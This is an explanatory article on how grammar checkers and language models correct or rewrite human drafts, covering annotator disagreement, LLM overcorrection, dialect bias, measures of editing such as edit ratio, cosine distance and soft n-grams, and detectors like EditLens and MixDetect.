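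A user's instruction to a chatbot only roughly indicates which of these changes the text will undergo. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses 31 editing prompts in eight categories: grammar, flow, clarity, tone, paraphrase, adding detail, structure and concision. Only the grammar category plainly calls for minimal correction, and only "adding detail" plainly calls for new content. A request for a clearer or friendlier text could lead to anything from a few fluency edits to a complete rewrite, and a request for concision can remove facts along with words.

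### Why a correction can need a guess

"She have lived" is easy to correct because the rest of the sentence leaves little doubt about what the writer meant. In "She live in Leeds for ten years", the corrector has to choose between "lived" and "has lived". Both are grammatical, but "lived" means she has probably left Leeds, while "has lived" means she is still there. The rule of making the fewest changes favours "lived", which alters one word and adds none, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. The corrector has to look for clues in the surrounding text or ask the writer, and a program that works on one sentence at a time can't do either.

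Some drafts are so garbled that the corrector has to guess the intended words. In JFLEG, a dataset of corrected learner English, a sentence about the 2006 World Cup ends "as many conch wanna term work". A human corrector wrote that many coaches wanted teamwork. That guess is very likely right, but it depends on knowing something about football.

Correctors can also edit the same phrase differently without changing its meaning much. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten people correct the same student essays. One student wrote that social media "has been playing a vital important role". Two of the ten kept only "vital", one kept only "important", and two wrote "vitally important". One joined the two words with "and", one put a comma between them, and at least two left the phrase alone. A reader would hardly notice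 the difference, but a language model trained on the corrected essays would learn a different phrase from each version, usually not the student's own.

### How far human correctors disagree

The ten annotators were native speakers of British English, and many had a background in teaching, proofreading or linguistics. They corrected 50 essays by students in Singapore, about 30,000 words, and marked the smallest piece of text that contained each error. The most active annotator made 5,560 edits, roughly 18 per 100 words, and the least active made 2,391, roughly 8 per 100 words. They produced ten different versions of one sentence, which began "To put it in the nutshell". Eight of them changed "the nutshell" to "a nutshell", one replaced the idiom with "In summary", and one left it unchanged.

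Much of this variety is harmless, since a sentence can have several good corrections. But people also disagree about whether a sentence needs correcting at all. Bryant and Ng cite an earlier experiment in which three people judged whether each of 200 sentences was correct. Their agreement scores were 0.16, 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other researchers use a more lenient test, in which a second person proofreads sentences that a colleague has already corrected, and the score is the share left unchanged. In *UA-GEC* (2021), a Ukrainian dataset with two annotators, the score was 64% or 75%, depending on who went first. *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022) reports an average of 83%, the highest of the scores here, which still means that the second person changed about one sentence in six. For English,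 both papers cite the same 2010 study but give different figures. *UA-GEC* gives 37% and 59%, while the Czech paper gives an average of 63%.

How often two people correct a sentence identically depends heavily on their instructions. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016), in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, asked experts and crowdworkers to correct about 1,300 sentences from the same essays. One set of corrections was to make as few changes as possible, and the other was to make each sentence read as if a native speaker had written it. Two experts produced identical versions of 38.7% of the sentences under the minimal instruction and 15.3% under the fluency instruction. For crowdworkers, the figures were 21.8% and 5.9%. About half of the experts' identical versions were sentences that both had left unchanged, so even under the minimal instruction they made the same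 correction in only about a fifth of the sentences.

The disagreement limits what any automatic system can score. Researchers usually compare a system's changes with those of human annotators. Precision (P) is the share of the system's changes that match an annotator's, and recall (R) is the share of the annotators' corrections that the system made. The usual score in GEC combines the two:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

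The formula gives precision more weight because researchers regard a wrong correction as worse than a missed error. A cautious system with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 67%, while one with the two figures reversed scores 44%. When Bryant and Ng used the formula to score the human annotators against each other, they did not get above 75%, although each sentence was scored against whichever colleague's version matched it best.

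### The dispute over grammaticality and fluency

Sakaguchi and colleagues argued that grammatical error correction should aim for fluent sentences, not just grammatical ones. In their example, a student wrote, "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." Changing "shorten" to "shortened" makes the sentence grammatical, but a native speaker wouldn't put it that way. They preferred "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us." A system would have received no credit for that version on most datasets of the time, because annotators had to assign each error to a category such as "verb form" or "preposition", which encouraged them to fix what fitted a category and leave awkward phrasing alone.

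To test whether readers agreed, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rank different corrections of 300 sentences by how grammatical they were and how well they kept the meaning. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the fluency edits. On a scale calculated from the rankings, the uncorrected sentences scored −2.9, the experts' minimal corrections 0.3 and their fluency edits 1.2. Minimal correction therefore achieved more than three-quarters of the total improvement, with about half as many changes per sentence as fluency editing.

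One drawback of preferring fluency is that an edit can add new content, as in an example from the paper. A student had written, "Genetic disorder may or may not be hirataged hereditary disease", and had added that it can be hard to find out whether one has such a disease. A crowdworker under the fluency instruction, which asked only for natural English, turned this into a sentence about genetic factors that can "manifest overtly as disease, or simply be carried", and about a "genetic predisposition". It reads well, but the student had mentioned neither carriers nor predispositions. Although the readers had to take meaning into account, they ranked the crowdworkers' fluency edits about as highly as the experts'.

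JFLEG was an attempt to collect fluency edits with less free rewriting. It contains 1,511 sentences from English-language test essays, each with four corrections by crowdworkers. The correctors were asked to make the sentences sound natural to a native speaker while keeping as much of the original as possible. One learner wrote, "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it." A minimal correction ends with "people are dragged to buy it", which is grammatical but odd. The fluency edit uses "compelled" instead.

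The crowdworkers mostly made small repairs. In a sample of 100 corrections, Napoles and colleagues found a minimal edit in 69% and a fluency edit in 25%. About a quarter of the corrected sentences still sounded awkward. On average, the four correctors' versions of a sentence differed from one another by 15 letters and from the original by 13.

Supporters of minimal correction mostly had teaching in mind. A learner who gets back "has shortened" can see which rule applied, which is harder to see in a rewritten sentence. Minimal correction also keeps a much better record of how people write, though neither side was concerned with that. For a commercial product, the readers' ranking favours fluency editing, which probably helps explain why writing tools expanded from correcting errors to improving style. Joel Tetreault, one of the JFLEG researchers, worked at Grammarly when the paper came out.

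### What language models do when told only to correct

A language model prompted to fix errors often changes correct text as well, which researchers call overcorrection. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) traces the problem to pre-training. A model trained to produce likely text tends to replace an unusual phrase with a likelier one, even if the original was correct.

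Leading models of early 2026 still overcorrect. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, on essays mostly in learner English. The simplest prompt asked the models to fix all grammar and spelling errors and copy correct sentences unchanged. All the models found many of the errors but also made many other changes. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision on the main test set was about 53%, so nearly half of its changes matched none of the annotators' corrections.

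That figure is an upper limit on overcorrection, because a change can differ from the annotators' and still repair a real error, as the ten versions of the "nutshell" sentence show. But Karpo and Chernodub also describe synonym swaps, stylistic polishing and rephrased clauses in sentences that were already well formed, and those changes are overcorrections.

More careful prompts help a great deal. Karpo and Chernodub told the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase. They then added eight worked examples and a list of 25 permitted kinds of error, and finally had another language model help refine the prompt over about a hundred attempts. Gemini's precision rose to 74% with the examples and the list, and to 82% with the refined prompt. The refined prompt brought its F0.5 to 78.3%, almost the same as the 78.7% of the best single model trained specifically for minimal correction. On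 a separate development set, however, the plain instruction to make minimal edits lowered recall by between 6 and 22 percentage points, so the models missed more real errors.

The amount of text in one request also affected how much was rewritten, which the researchers had not expected. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 at once. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model processing many sentences has less attention left for stylistic changes, but they did not test this explanation. If the effect carries over to ordinary use, pasting single sentences into a chatbot will lead to more rewriting than pasting the whole page.

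Few people refine a proofreading prompt over a hundred attempts. Someone who types "fix the grammar" is much closer to the simplest prompt in the experiment, so the lower precision better reflects what ordinary chatbot users get. It is less informative about commercial checkers, which may use refined prompts or specially trained models.

Overcorrection also makes up a larger share of the changes when the draft is good. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested smaller open models, giving each four worked examples. The precision of Llama-3.1-8B was 66% on JFLEG, where nearly every sentence needs work; 52% on the learner essays; and 20% on CWEB-G, a collection of website text with few errors. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B did better but followed the same pattern, with 29% and 36% on the website text.

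Part of this drop in precision occurs because the text has fewer errors to fix. Suppose a model fixes every error and also makes one needless change per 100 words. If the draft has ten errors per 100 words, precision is 10 out of 11, or 91%. If it has one error per 100 words, precision falls to 50%, although the model behaves the same way. A corpus builder would want the number of needless changes per 100 words, which precision alone doesn't give. Still, much web text resembles CWEB-G more than it resembles learner essays, and most of the changes a model makes to such text may be needless.

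Goto and colleagues reduced the problem by asking a model for eight corrections of each sentence and keeping only the edits that appeared in enough of them. The idea is that a missing article has one obvious repair, which will appear in nearly every version, while stylistic changes vary between versions. On the website text, the method worked best when it kept only edits that all eight versions shared. This nearly doubled Llama's precision to 38% but cut its recall from 62% to 33%.

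Models asked only to correct a text sometimes do just that. In an example from Thai and colleagues, a model told to "Fix any mistakes" corrected only the spelling and grammar of a paragraph, while a request to make the same paragraph more descriptive led to a substantial rewrite. If a record shows that someone asked only for corrections, light editing is more likely but not certain.

### When the meaning or the voice changes

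Some corrections change what a text claims, a risk that predates chatbots. One of the four systems that Napoles and colleagues tested in 2017 used an early neural translation model, and it changed the meaning of 15 sentences out of 100. It turned a learner's sentence, "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly", into "First, please let me buy something bad." The system was still the best of the four by most other measures, because its sentences were the most fluent.

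Current models rarely make such obvious errors, so their changes can be harder to notice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with one of several instructions, such as to make minimal edits or to fix only the grammar. In a numerical comparison of the texts, even the grammar edits changed the meaning significantly, and they changed it more than the students' own revisions did, even though the students were free to rework their arguments.

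One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is the opposite claim. The edit kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. It also dropped "perhaps", replaced the informal "perks" and "cons", and added a point about production costs, none of which corrected an error.

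This is an imperfect test of grammar correction, however, because the models were also given the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims and evidence. The instruction to leave the content alone therefore conflicted with advice on how to improve it. The three models were also smaller, cheaper versions. The essays are good evidence that a grammar-only instruction can fail when a conversation contains other advice, as many conversations with chatbots do, but they don't show how often it fails when a user asks only for proofreading.

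Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. People who went well beyond correction and had the chatbot write a large part of the essay were more likely to say that the result was not in their own voice. About half of those with access to the chatbot used it only lightly or not at all.

### Dialect as error

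Any correction assumes a standard. Sakaguchi and colleagues chose Standard Written English, and note that a different community of speakers would judge sentences differently. African American English, for instance, has its own consistent grammatical rules. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists some of them, including one that a present-tense verb needs no "-s" after "he" or "she", as in "He eat". By that rule, "like" in the Leeds draft needs no correction. Whether the missing "s" is an error depends on who wrote the sentence, and a checker usually lacks that information.

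Language models tend to favour standard English over dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets in African American English paired with Standard American English versions. Each model was given the beginning of a sentence and chose between a dialect continuation and a standard one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the dataset, all six favoured the standard continuation even when the beginning was in dialect. The preference was strongest for features of sentence structure, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

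The experiment doesn't show how often a grammar tool would rewrite these tweets, because choosing a continuation is a different task from correcting a text. Another language model wrote the standard versions, so the six models may have chosen them partly because they were machine-written. Even so, a model with this preference may tend to change the dialect whenever an instruction allows it.

Correction can remove meaning as well as the writer's voice, because some dialect forms carry meaning that the nearest standard form lacks. In African American English, "They be waking up too early" describes something that happens again and again. If a checker changes "be" to "are", the sentence may describe only what is happening now. "They been left" means that they left a long time ago. The obvious correction, "They have left", would also be true if they had left a minute ago.

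## Measuring how far a tool has changed a draft

Anyone who has both the draft and the finished text can check a writer's claim that a tool only fixed the grammar. Several measures quantify the difference between the two texts, but they count different things, so an edit can look slight on one measure and drastic on another. All of them require the draft, which a published web page almost never includes. Detectors can only estimate the same numbers from the finished text.

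### Counting changed words

The simplest measure is the edit ratio. It uses the same edit distance as a spelling checker, but with whole words in place of letters:

edit ratio = (words inserted + words deleted + words substituted) / words in the longer text

The numerator is the smallest number of changes that turns the draft into the result. Identical texts have a ratio of 0. The Leeds draft, "She have lived in Leeds since ten years and like it very much", has 13 words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, its first three edited versions come out as follows:

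| Version | Word edits | Words in the longer text | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal correction | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Fluency edit | 6 | 13 | 0.46 |
| Paraphrase | 13 | 15 | 0.87 |

The minimal correction substitutes "has", "for" and "likes". The fluency edit also makes two substitutions in the first half, then inserts "really", replaces "like" with "enjoys" and deletes "very" and "much". The order of the three ratios matches most people's sense of how much each editor changed.

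That match can easily fail. If the minimal correction had replaced "like" with "hates" instead of "likes", the sentence would read "She has lived in Leeds for ten years and hates it very much", and its ratio would still be 0.23. The formula gives every substitution the same weight, whether it corrects a verb ending or reverses the writer's meaning.

Moving words adds many edits to the count. The paraphrase keeps five words of the draft, but the calculation matches only "and" and "very" because the other three are in a different order. If an editor makes the three minimal corrections and also swaps the two halves, the result is "She likes it very much and has lived in Leeds for ten years". Ten of those 13 words are the writer's own, but the change takes 12 word edits, for a ratio of 0.92, which is higher than the paraphrase's.

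Jaccard distance, which Thai and colleagues use in one of their tests, avoids this by ignoring word order. It is 1 minus the fraction of all distinct words in the two texts that appear in both. The swapped sentence scores 0.38 and the paraphrase 0.78, which is more sensible. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a distance of 0.

The edit ratio can also be the same for very different changes to a longer text. If a tool replaces 50 words of a 100-word draft, deletes 50, or keeps all 100 and adds another 100 at the end, the ratio is 0.5 each time. After the deletion, every remaining word is the writer's, but in the other two cases half the words come from the tool.

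Shan and colleagues used the edit ratio to check how much language models changed a text when asked for a certain amount of editing. Three open models edited human texts under the 31 prompts described earlier, each with a target ratio of 30%, 50% or 70%. The models overshot these targets. Of the 273,420 edited texts analyzed, 52% had a measured ratio between 60% and 80%, and only 12% were under 40%, although about a third of the requests had set a target of 30%. Some prompts, such as the one asking the model to add a short story, made a low ratio hard to reach, and only one asked purely for corrections. Still, the target stated in a prompt is poor evidence of how much a model changed the text.

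Shan and colleagues assigned fully generated texts a ratio of 1, the top of the scale, rather than measuring it, because these texts have no draft to compare with. Two unrelated English texts would usually score a little below 1, because common words such as "the" and "of" line up by chance.

### Comparing meaning with embeddings

Thai and colleagues wanted measures that would detect similar meaning in different words, so they used text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Thai and colleagues chose Linq-Embed-Mistral, which produces 4,096 numbers for a text of any length it can process.

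Cosine distance measures how far two vectors differ in direction:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the draft's vector and b is the result's, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. To get a · b, a program multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the products. For example, if a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), then a · b is 24 and each length is 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

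An embedding represents the text as a whole, so swapping the halves of the Leeds sentence should barely change it. The embedding of a faithful paraphrase should also stay close to that of the draft. Whether that is a strength depends on why the builder wants to keep machine text out. If the concern is that a new model will learn another model's typical word choices, a small distance is misleading when the draft has been completely reworded.

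Embeddings are meant to capture meaning, but they do so less reliably than that suggests. Embedding models often put sentences like "she likes it" and "she hates it" close together because they share a subject matter, even though their meanings are opposite. Reversing one verb in a 300-word text would move the vector even less. Thai and colleagues chose their embedding model for its overall results on a standard benchmark and did not train it to detect the effects of editing.

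### Matching phrases instead of whole texts

Their other measure, soft n-grams, works on short phrases. An n-gram is a run of n words. A program lists every phrase in the draft and in the result between a chosen minimum and maximum length, including phrases that overlap. It makes an embedding of each phrase and looks for close matches:

soft n-grams score = phrases in the result with a close match in the draft / all phrases in the result

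Two phrases are a close match if their cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) reaches a preset threshold. At a threshold of 1, only identical phrases match. The minimal correction of the Leeds draft contains 12 two-word phrases, and six of them, such as "lived in" and "ten years", also occur in the draft, so its score would be 0.5. At a lower threshold, "she has" would probably match "she have" and the score would rise. None of the paraphrase's 14 two-word phrases occurs in the draft, but "a decade" might match "ten years" if the threshold were low enough.

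A high score means the two texts are similar, unlike a high edit ratio. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a measure of change that can be compared with the cosine distance.

The score depends only on where the phrases in the result came from, so phrases missing from the result do not affect it. If a tool cuts the Leeds sentence down to "She have lived in Leeds", every remaining phrase is in the draft and the score is 1, the same as for an unchanged sentence. (A cut in the middle of a sentence can create a new phrase or two where the ends meet.) For a corpus builder this is partly reasonable, since a shortened text still consists of the person's words. But a deletion can change what a sentence claims. Removing "not" reverses the claim, and removing "perhaps", as Claude Haiku did in the essay on self-driving cars, makes it more certain than the writer was.

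In practice, shortening a text rarely means only deleting parts of it. When Thai and colleagues ran texts through nine of Grammarly's ready-made commands, "Summarize this" was one of the two most invasive on both soft n-grams and cosine distance. If Grammarly had only cut sentences, the soft n-grams score would have shown almost no change, so it must have reworded the text it kept.

### Whether people agree with the measures

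In an October 2025 preprint, Thai and colleagues tested both measures against the judgement of three annotators who read a lot of both human and machine writing. Each of the 100 comparisons consisted of a human text of 50 to 300 words and two versions edited by a language model. The annotators chose the version with more AI edits or called a tie. Both versions had to be within 15 words of the original's length, so that annotators couldn't simply pick the one whose length had changed most.

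The researchers then treated each measure as a fourth annotator and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a score for agreement within a group:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.67 for the group including cosine distance and 0.66 for the group including soft n-grams. If annotators chose each version about equally often, two members of a group would disagree on half the comparisons by chance, so an alpha of 0.67 would mean that they disagreed on about 16 or 17 in 100.

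Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to aim for at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. The two results are at the lower limit of that range, and they leave out the annotators' ties. When Thai and colleagues counted ties and sorted the measures' scores into four to six bands, alpha fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, which they call moderate agreement. Each alpha covers three people and one measure, so it combines the people's disagreements with each other and their disagreements with the measure. The preprint does not give a figure for agreement among the people alone.

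The result supports using either measure to rank edited versions of a text, though with some mistakes. It is weaker evidence for a corpus builder's purposes. The researchers kept the lengths similar, which excluded summaries and expansions, and with them the deletions that soft n-grams overlook. Few of the comparisons can have involved light correction, since only six of the 303 editing prompts in the study's collection are about grammar and mechanics. The annotators also judged only which of two texts had more AI edits, not whether a text was still the writer's own or at what point it stopped being so.

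### Separating how many words changed from how much they changed

All of these measures produce one number for a whole text. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each word of the edited text by comparing that text with the draft, and uses the scores to train a detector.

A program first finds runs of words that are identical in both texts, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and uses them as fixed points. Between two fixed points, it pairs the remaining words of the draft with those of the result. It picks the pairing with the highest total similarity that keeps the words in order. Similarity here is the cosine similarity between word embeddings that take the surrounding sentence into account. Each word in the result then gets one of three labels:

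- Keep: the word is the same as in the draft. It counts as unedited.
- Substitute: the word is paired with a different word in the draft. Its intensity is 1 minus the similarity of the pair, so a near-synonym gets a low value.
- Insert: the word has no partner in the draft. Its intensity is 1, the maximum.

Deleted words get no label, because they have no position in the result.

Three numbers for the whole text follow from the labels. Editing scope, Q, is the share of words in the result that the tool substituted or inserted. Editing intensity, M, is the average intensity of those words. The overall magnitude, S, is their product:

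S = Q × M

In the fluency edit of the Leeds draft, four of the 12 words are new: "has", "for", "really" and "enjoys". Q is 4/12, or 0.33. "Really" is an insertion, so its intensity is 1. If the three substitutions had intensities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, M would be 1.6/4, or 0.4, and S would be about 0.13.

The advantage of keeping Q and M apart is clearest in a longer text. S is 0.08 whether a tool edits 40% of the words at an average intensity of 0.2 or 10% of them at 0.8. In a 500-word article, the first case could mean 200 words swapped for near-synonyms, and the second 50 words of largely new material. A builder who fears inherited habits should worry more about the 200 swaps, because the model made a choice at two words in every five. The 50 words may bring in new claims, but if they are all in one paragraph, the builder could cut it and keep the rest.

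Bao and colleagues found that requests for heavier polishing mostly raised scope and changed intensity much less. Their detector estimated both from the finished text, but the result fits with overcorrection, which adds needless changes to sentences that had no errors.

The intensity values are open to doubt. In the example, "really" adds more to the total than the three substitutions combined because it is an insertion. Articles cause a bigger problem, because learners of English often leave out "a" and "the", and every article a checker restores gets the maximum intensity. Swapping "likes" for "hates" might get a fraction of that, since the two words occur in similar contexts. An ordinary grammar correction can therefore get a higher intensity than a change that reverses a claim. Words that an editor moves can also count as insertions, because the pairing has to keep the words in order.

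### Text that can be divided between authors and text that cannot

The earlier distinction between heterogeneous and homogeneous text explains why these measures compare versions rather than count each author's words. If a person writes 150 words of a letter and a language model continues with 50 more, the letter is heterogeneous and the model's share is 25%. With the person's part as the draft, the edit ratio is also 0.25 (50/200), as are Q and S, because all the new words are insertions with an intensity of 1.

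If a person asks a model to make all 200 words of a draft flow better, the writer's and the model's contributions are mixed throughout the text and can't be counted separately. For example, in "Leeds has been her home for a decade", the model chose the word "decade", but the writer supplied the fact that it had been ten years.

Comparing two versions avoids that problem, but a writer who thoroughly revises her own article can produce as large an edit ratio or cosine distance as a chatbot would. The numbers therefore measure a tool's influence only if there is a record that the tool made the changes.

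The measurement also depends on which version counts as the draft. If a writer runs a text through a checker ten times and each round changes a different 5% of the words, half the text has changed by the end, although comparing each version with the previous one gives a ratio of 0.05. A builder with access to a document's version history would need to compare the finished text with the last version before any tool changed it.

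### Which measure suits which concern

The best measure depends on why a human-only corpus is being built. If the corpus is meant to record how people write, every change matters, including deletions, and the edit ratio counts them all. The edit ratio also penalizes moved words heavily, but that is not a serious problem here because word order is part of how people write.

The relevant quantity for model collapse and inherited habits is how many words in the finished text a model chose. Scope comes closest to measuring this. It leaves out deletions, which add no new words to the corpus, though a tool that regularly deleted the same kinds of phrase would still make those phrases rarer. The edit ratio is a rougher substitute, and cosine distance is a poor one because it can be small even when nearly every word is new.

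If the builder cares most about whether the ideas are still the writer's, none of the measures is good enough. Cosine distance and soft n-grams were designed to track meaning, but a reversed verb or an invented detail can have little effect on them. Suppose a tool adds one false sentence of 15 words to an article of 1,000. The edit ratio is 15/1,015, or 0.015, and a builder who saw only that number would mistake the change for a few corrected typos.

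The measures also don't distinguish necessary corrections from needless changes. Replacing "very much" with "a lot" counts as two word edits, the same as correcting "have" and "since". In *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. Both mainly measure how similar two texts are and give little indication of whether a revision improved anything.

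### Why no cut-off follows from the numbers

To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues scored edited texts from 0, which they treated as fully human, to 1, which they treated as fully machine-written. A text scored 0 if its cosine distance from the draft was at most 0.03, or if its soft n-grams measure of change was at most 0.06. It scored 1 if the cosine distance was at least 0.15, or the soft n-grams measure at least 0.72. Values in between became scores between 0 and 1, so a cosine distance of 0.09, halfway between the limits, became 0.5.

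They set the upper limits at the values that best separated heavily edited human texts from machine-written counterparts of the same originals. The limit for cosine distance is low. A counterpart could be only 0.15 away from the original, even though the model hadn't produced it by editing that text, presumably because the two shared so much subject matter.

The lower limits matter more to a corpus builder. The researchers set them by inspecting edits and choosing values below which they considered the authorship still entirely human. That was a sensible way to train a detector, but the limits depend on the researchers' judgement about authorship. A builder with a stricter view could look at the same edits and choose 0.01.

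The texts of Shan and colleagues show no gap between light correction and full rewriting that would give a builder a better basis for a limit. About 6,000 texts had an edit ratio up to 20%, 26,000 between 20% and 40%, 96,000 between 40% and 60%, and 142,000 between 60% and 80%. The number fell only above 80%. Even a gap in this one dataset would not have settled much, because a different mix of prompts would have given different proportions.

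The same edit ratio can also reflect different kinds of change for different writers. The most active annotator in Bryant and Ng's study made about 18 edits per 100 words while correcting students' essays. If each edit changed one word, the edit ratio would be about 0.18, all of it from fixing what that annotator saw as errors. A professional journalist's draft has few errors to fix, so a tool that reached 0.18 there would mostly have replaced correct words. A limit of 0.15 would exclude the student's corrected essay but admit a journalist's article in which a model had needlessly changed every eighth word. A builder can accept that, but would have to justify the limit by something other than the edit ratio.

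## Recognising a tool's work in the finished text

Someone who downloads a web page for a corpus gets only the finished text, so a detector has to estimate the amount of editing from the words alone. Even the best possible detector would sometimes be wrong. One person may type "She has lived in Leeds for ten years and likes it very much", while another types a version with three errors and accepts a checker's corrections. The two published sentences are identical, so any detector will give them the same score, even though a tool corrected only one of them.

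### How detectors learn from drafts

To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues assembled 60,000 texts: about 18,800 human texts, a counterpart to each generated by a language model, and 22,400 human texts that a model had edited. For each edited text, the researchers used the draft to calculate a score from 0 to 1, and EditLens learned to predict that score from the edited text alone. The trained detector therefore doesn't need the draft.

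Thai and colleagues also describe the best score that any such detector could give a finished text y:

best score for y = average change from x to y, over all drafts x that could have become y

The estimate of how much a tool changed a text is an average over the drafts the text could have come from, with likelier drafts given more weight. If a text is full of phrases that chatbots often use, most of its likely drafts differ from it a great deal, so the average is high. A plain, correct sentence could have come from many drafts that needed no change and from some that needed a lot, so its average is low however much the tool actually changed. Light correction is therefore hard to detect, because a good correction produces a sentence that a person could easily have written.

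The most accurate version of EditLens is built on Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters. It gives a probability for each of four bands of editing, then averages the bands' values, weighted by those probabilities. If the bands had values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and a text received probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, its score would be about 0.43.

On 6,000 test texts, EditLens was 94.0% accurate at separating human texts from those a model had written or edited. With three categories (human, AI-edited and AI-generated), its accuracy was 90.2%, while the best competing three-way detector, GPTZero, scored 74.7%. Two older detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, scored about 69% on the two-way test. This is no better than labelling every text AI, because a model had written or edited 69% of them. Three of the four EditLens researchers work at Pangram Labs, which sells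 AI detection, so outside tests of their detector are especially useful.

Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on the same collection, using the word labels described earlier. For each word of a finished text, it estimates the probability that a model edited the word and how strong any such edit was. The estimated scope is the average probability. The estimated intensity is the average strength, weighted by those probabilities. In a text of two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and strengths of 0.5 and 1, the scope would be 0.5, the intensity 0.6 and the overall magnitude 0.3.

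MixDetect locates edits better than it judges their strength. Given one edited and one unedited word picked at random from the test texts, it would rate the edited word as more likely to have been edited 88.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.885, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But for replaced words, the correlation between estimated and actual strength was only 0.384.

With the three categories, MixDetect's average F1 score was 0.916. Like the F0.5 score used for grammar correction, F1 combines precision and recall, but it weights them equally. Bao and colleagues compared this result with 0.881 for a small public version of EditLens. The largest EditLens model had reached 0.904 on the same texts, so MixDetect's lead over it is slight. On emails, which were not in either detector's training data, MixDetect scored 0.865 and the large EditLens 0.866. The two detectors also rank texts in nearly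 the same order, but they learned from the same examples, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that either is right.

### Nine Grammarly commands on the same texts

Thai and colleagues tested Grammarly by applying each of the nine commands separately to 197 human-written texts. Grammarly returned no edit in a few cases, which left 1,768 edited texts. "Fix any mistakes" was the mildest command by median EditLens score, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" were the most invasive.

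Bao and colleagues ran MixDetect on the same Grammarly texts and compared each score with the original's. "Fix any mistakes" changed scope, intensity and overall magnitude only slightly. "Make it more detailed" and "Make it more descriptive" changed scope the most, because they spread new material through much of the text. "Paraphrase it" changed scope less than these did but changed intensity by a relatively large amount, meaning it altered the affected words more strongly. A builder who mainly wants to exclude invented content could treat high scope as a warning, though scope would also be high if a tool had swapped many words for synonyms.

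Correction had a small but consistent effect. MixDetect's overall score rose in 99.5% of the pairs, all but about nine. Even if all nine were corrections, the score still rose for about 95% of the corrected texts. But this comparison requires the original text. Human texts differ in their scores even before anyone uses a tool on them, and a reader who has only the finished text can't detect a rise smaller than those differences.

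The low EditLens score for "Fix any mistakes" comes partly from how the researchers trained the model. They gave very small edits a target score of 0, the same as untouched human text. Grammar prompts produced only 400 of the 22,381 edited texts used in training, or under 2%. EditLens therefore had few examples of correction to learn from, and some of those taught it to give a score of 0. The test also used commands to Grammarly's generative assistant, so it gives no direct evidence about the underlined suggestions that most users accept one at a time.

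### Is editing a weaker form of generation?

If editing left the same traces as generation, only fainter, a detector of generated text could find edited text by using a lower threshold. Shan and colleagues, at Boston University, tested this by comparing their 273,420 edited texts from 31 prompts with human and fully generated texts. They used 14 features of style, including sentence length, punctuation and measures of vocabulary.

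Lexical diversity and entropy distinguished generated text most reliably. Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was on average two standard deviations higher in generated text than in human text. Entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its use of words, was one standard deviation higher. A weaker form of generation should raise both a little.

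To measure the effect of editing, Shan and colleagues compared each edited text with its own draft:

d = average of (edited − draft) / standard deviation of (edited − draft)

Shan and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose slightly (d = 0.24) but entropy fell (d = −0.28), and concluded that editing leaves a different trace from generation. The length of the texts could also explain these changes. A shorter text repeats fewer words, which raises lexical diversity, and has room for fewer different words, which lowers entropy. Most kinds of editing in the study shortened the texts. Requests for concision shortened them most and had the largest rise in diversity (0.80) and the largest fall in entropy (−0.61). Requests for more detail lengthened the texts and raised entropy (0.47). The researchers checked the effect of length on generated text but report no such check for editing.

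The largest reported effect, a drastic fall in lexical density (d = −3.10), is also the most doubtful. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, rather than words like "the" and "of". When the results are broken down by type of editing, it rises in seven of the eight types and is almost unchanged in grammar correction, at −0.01. An average over all the texts can't fall sharply if it rises or stays level in every group, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. It is safest not to rely on lexical density as a sign of editing until someone resolves the conflict.

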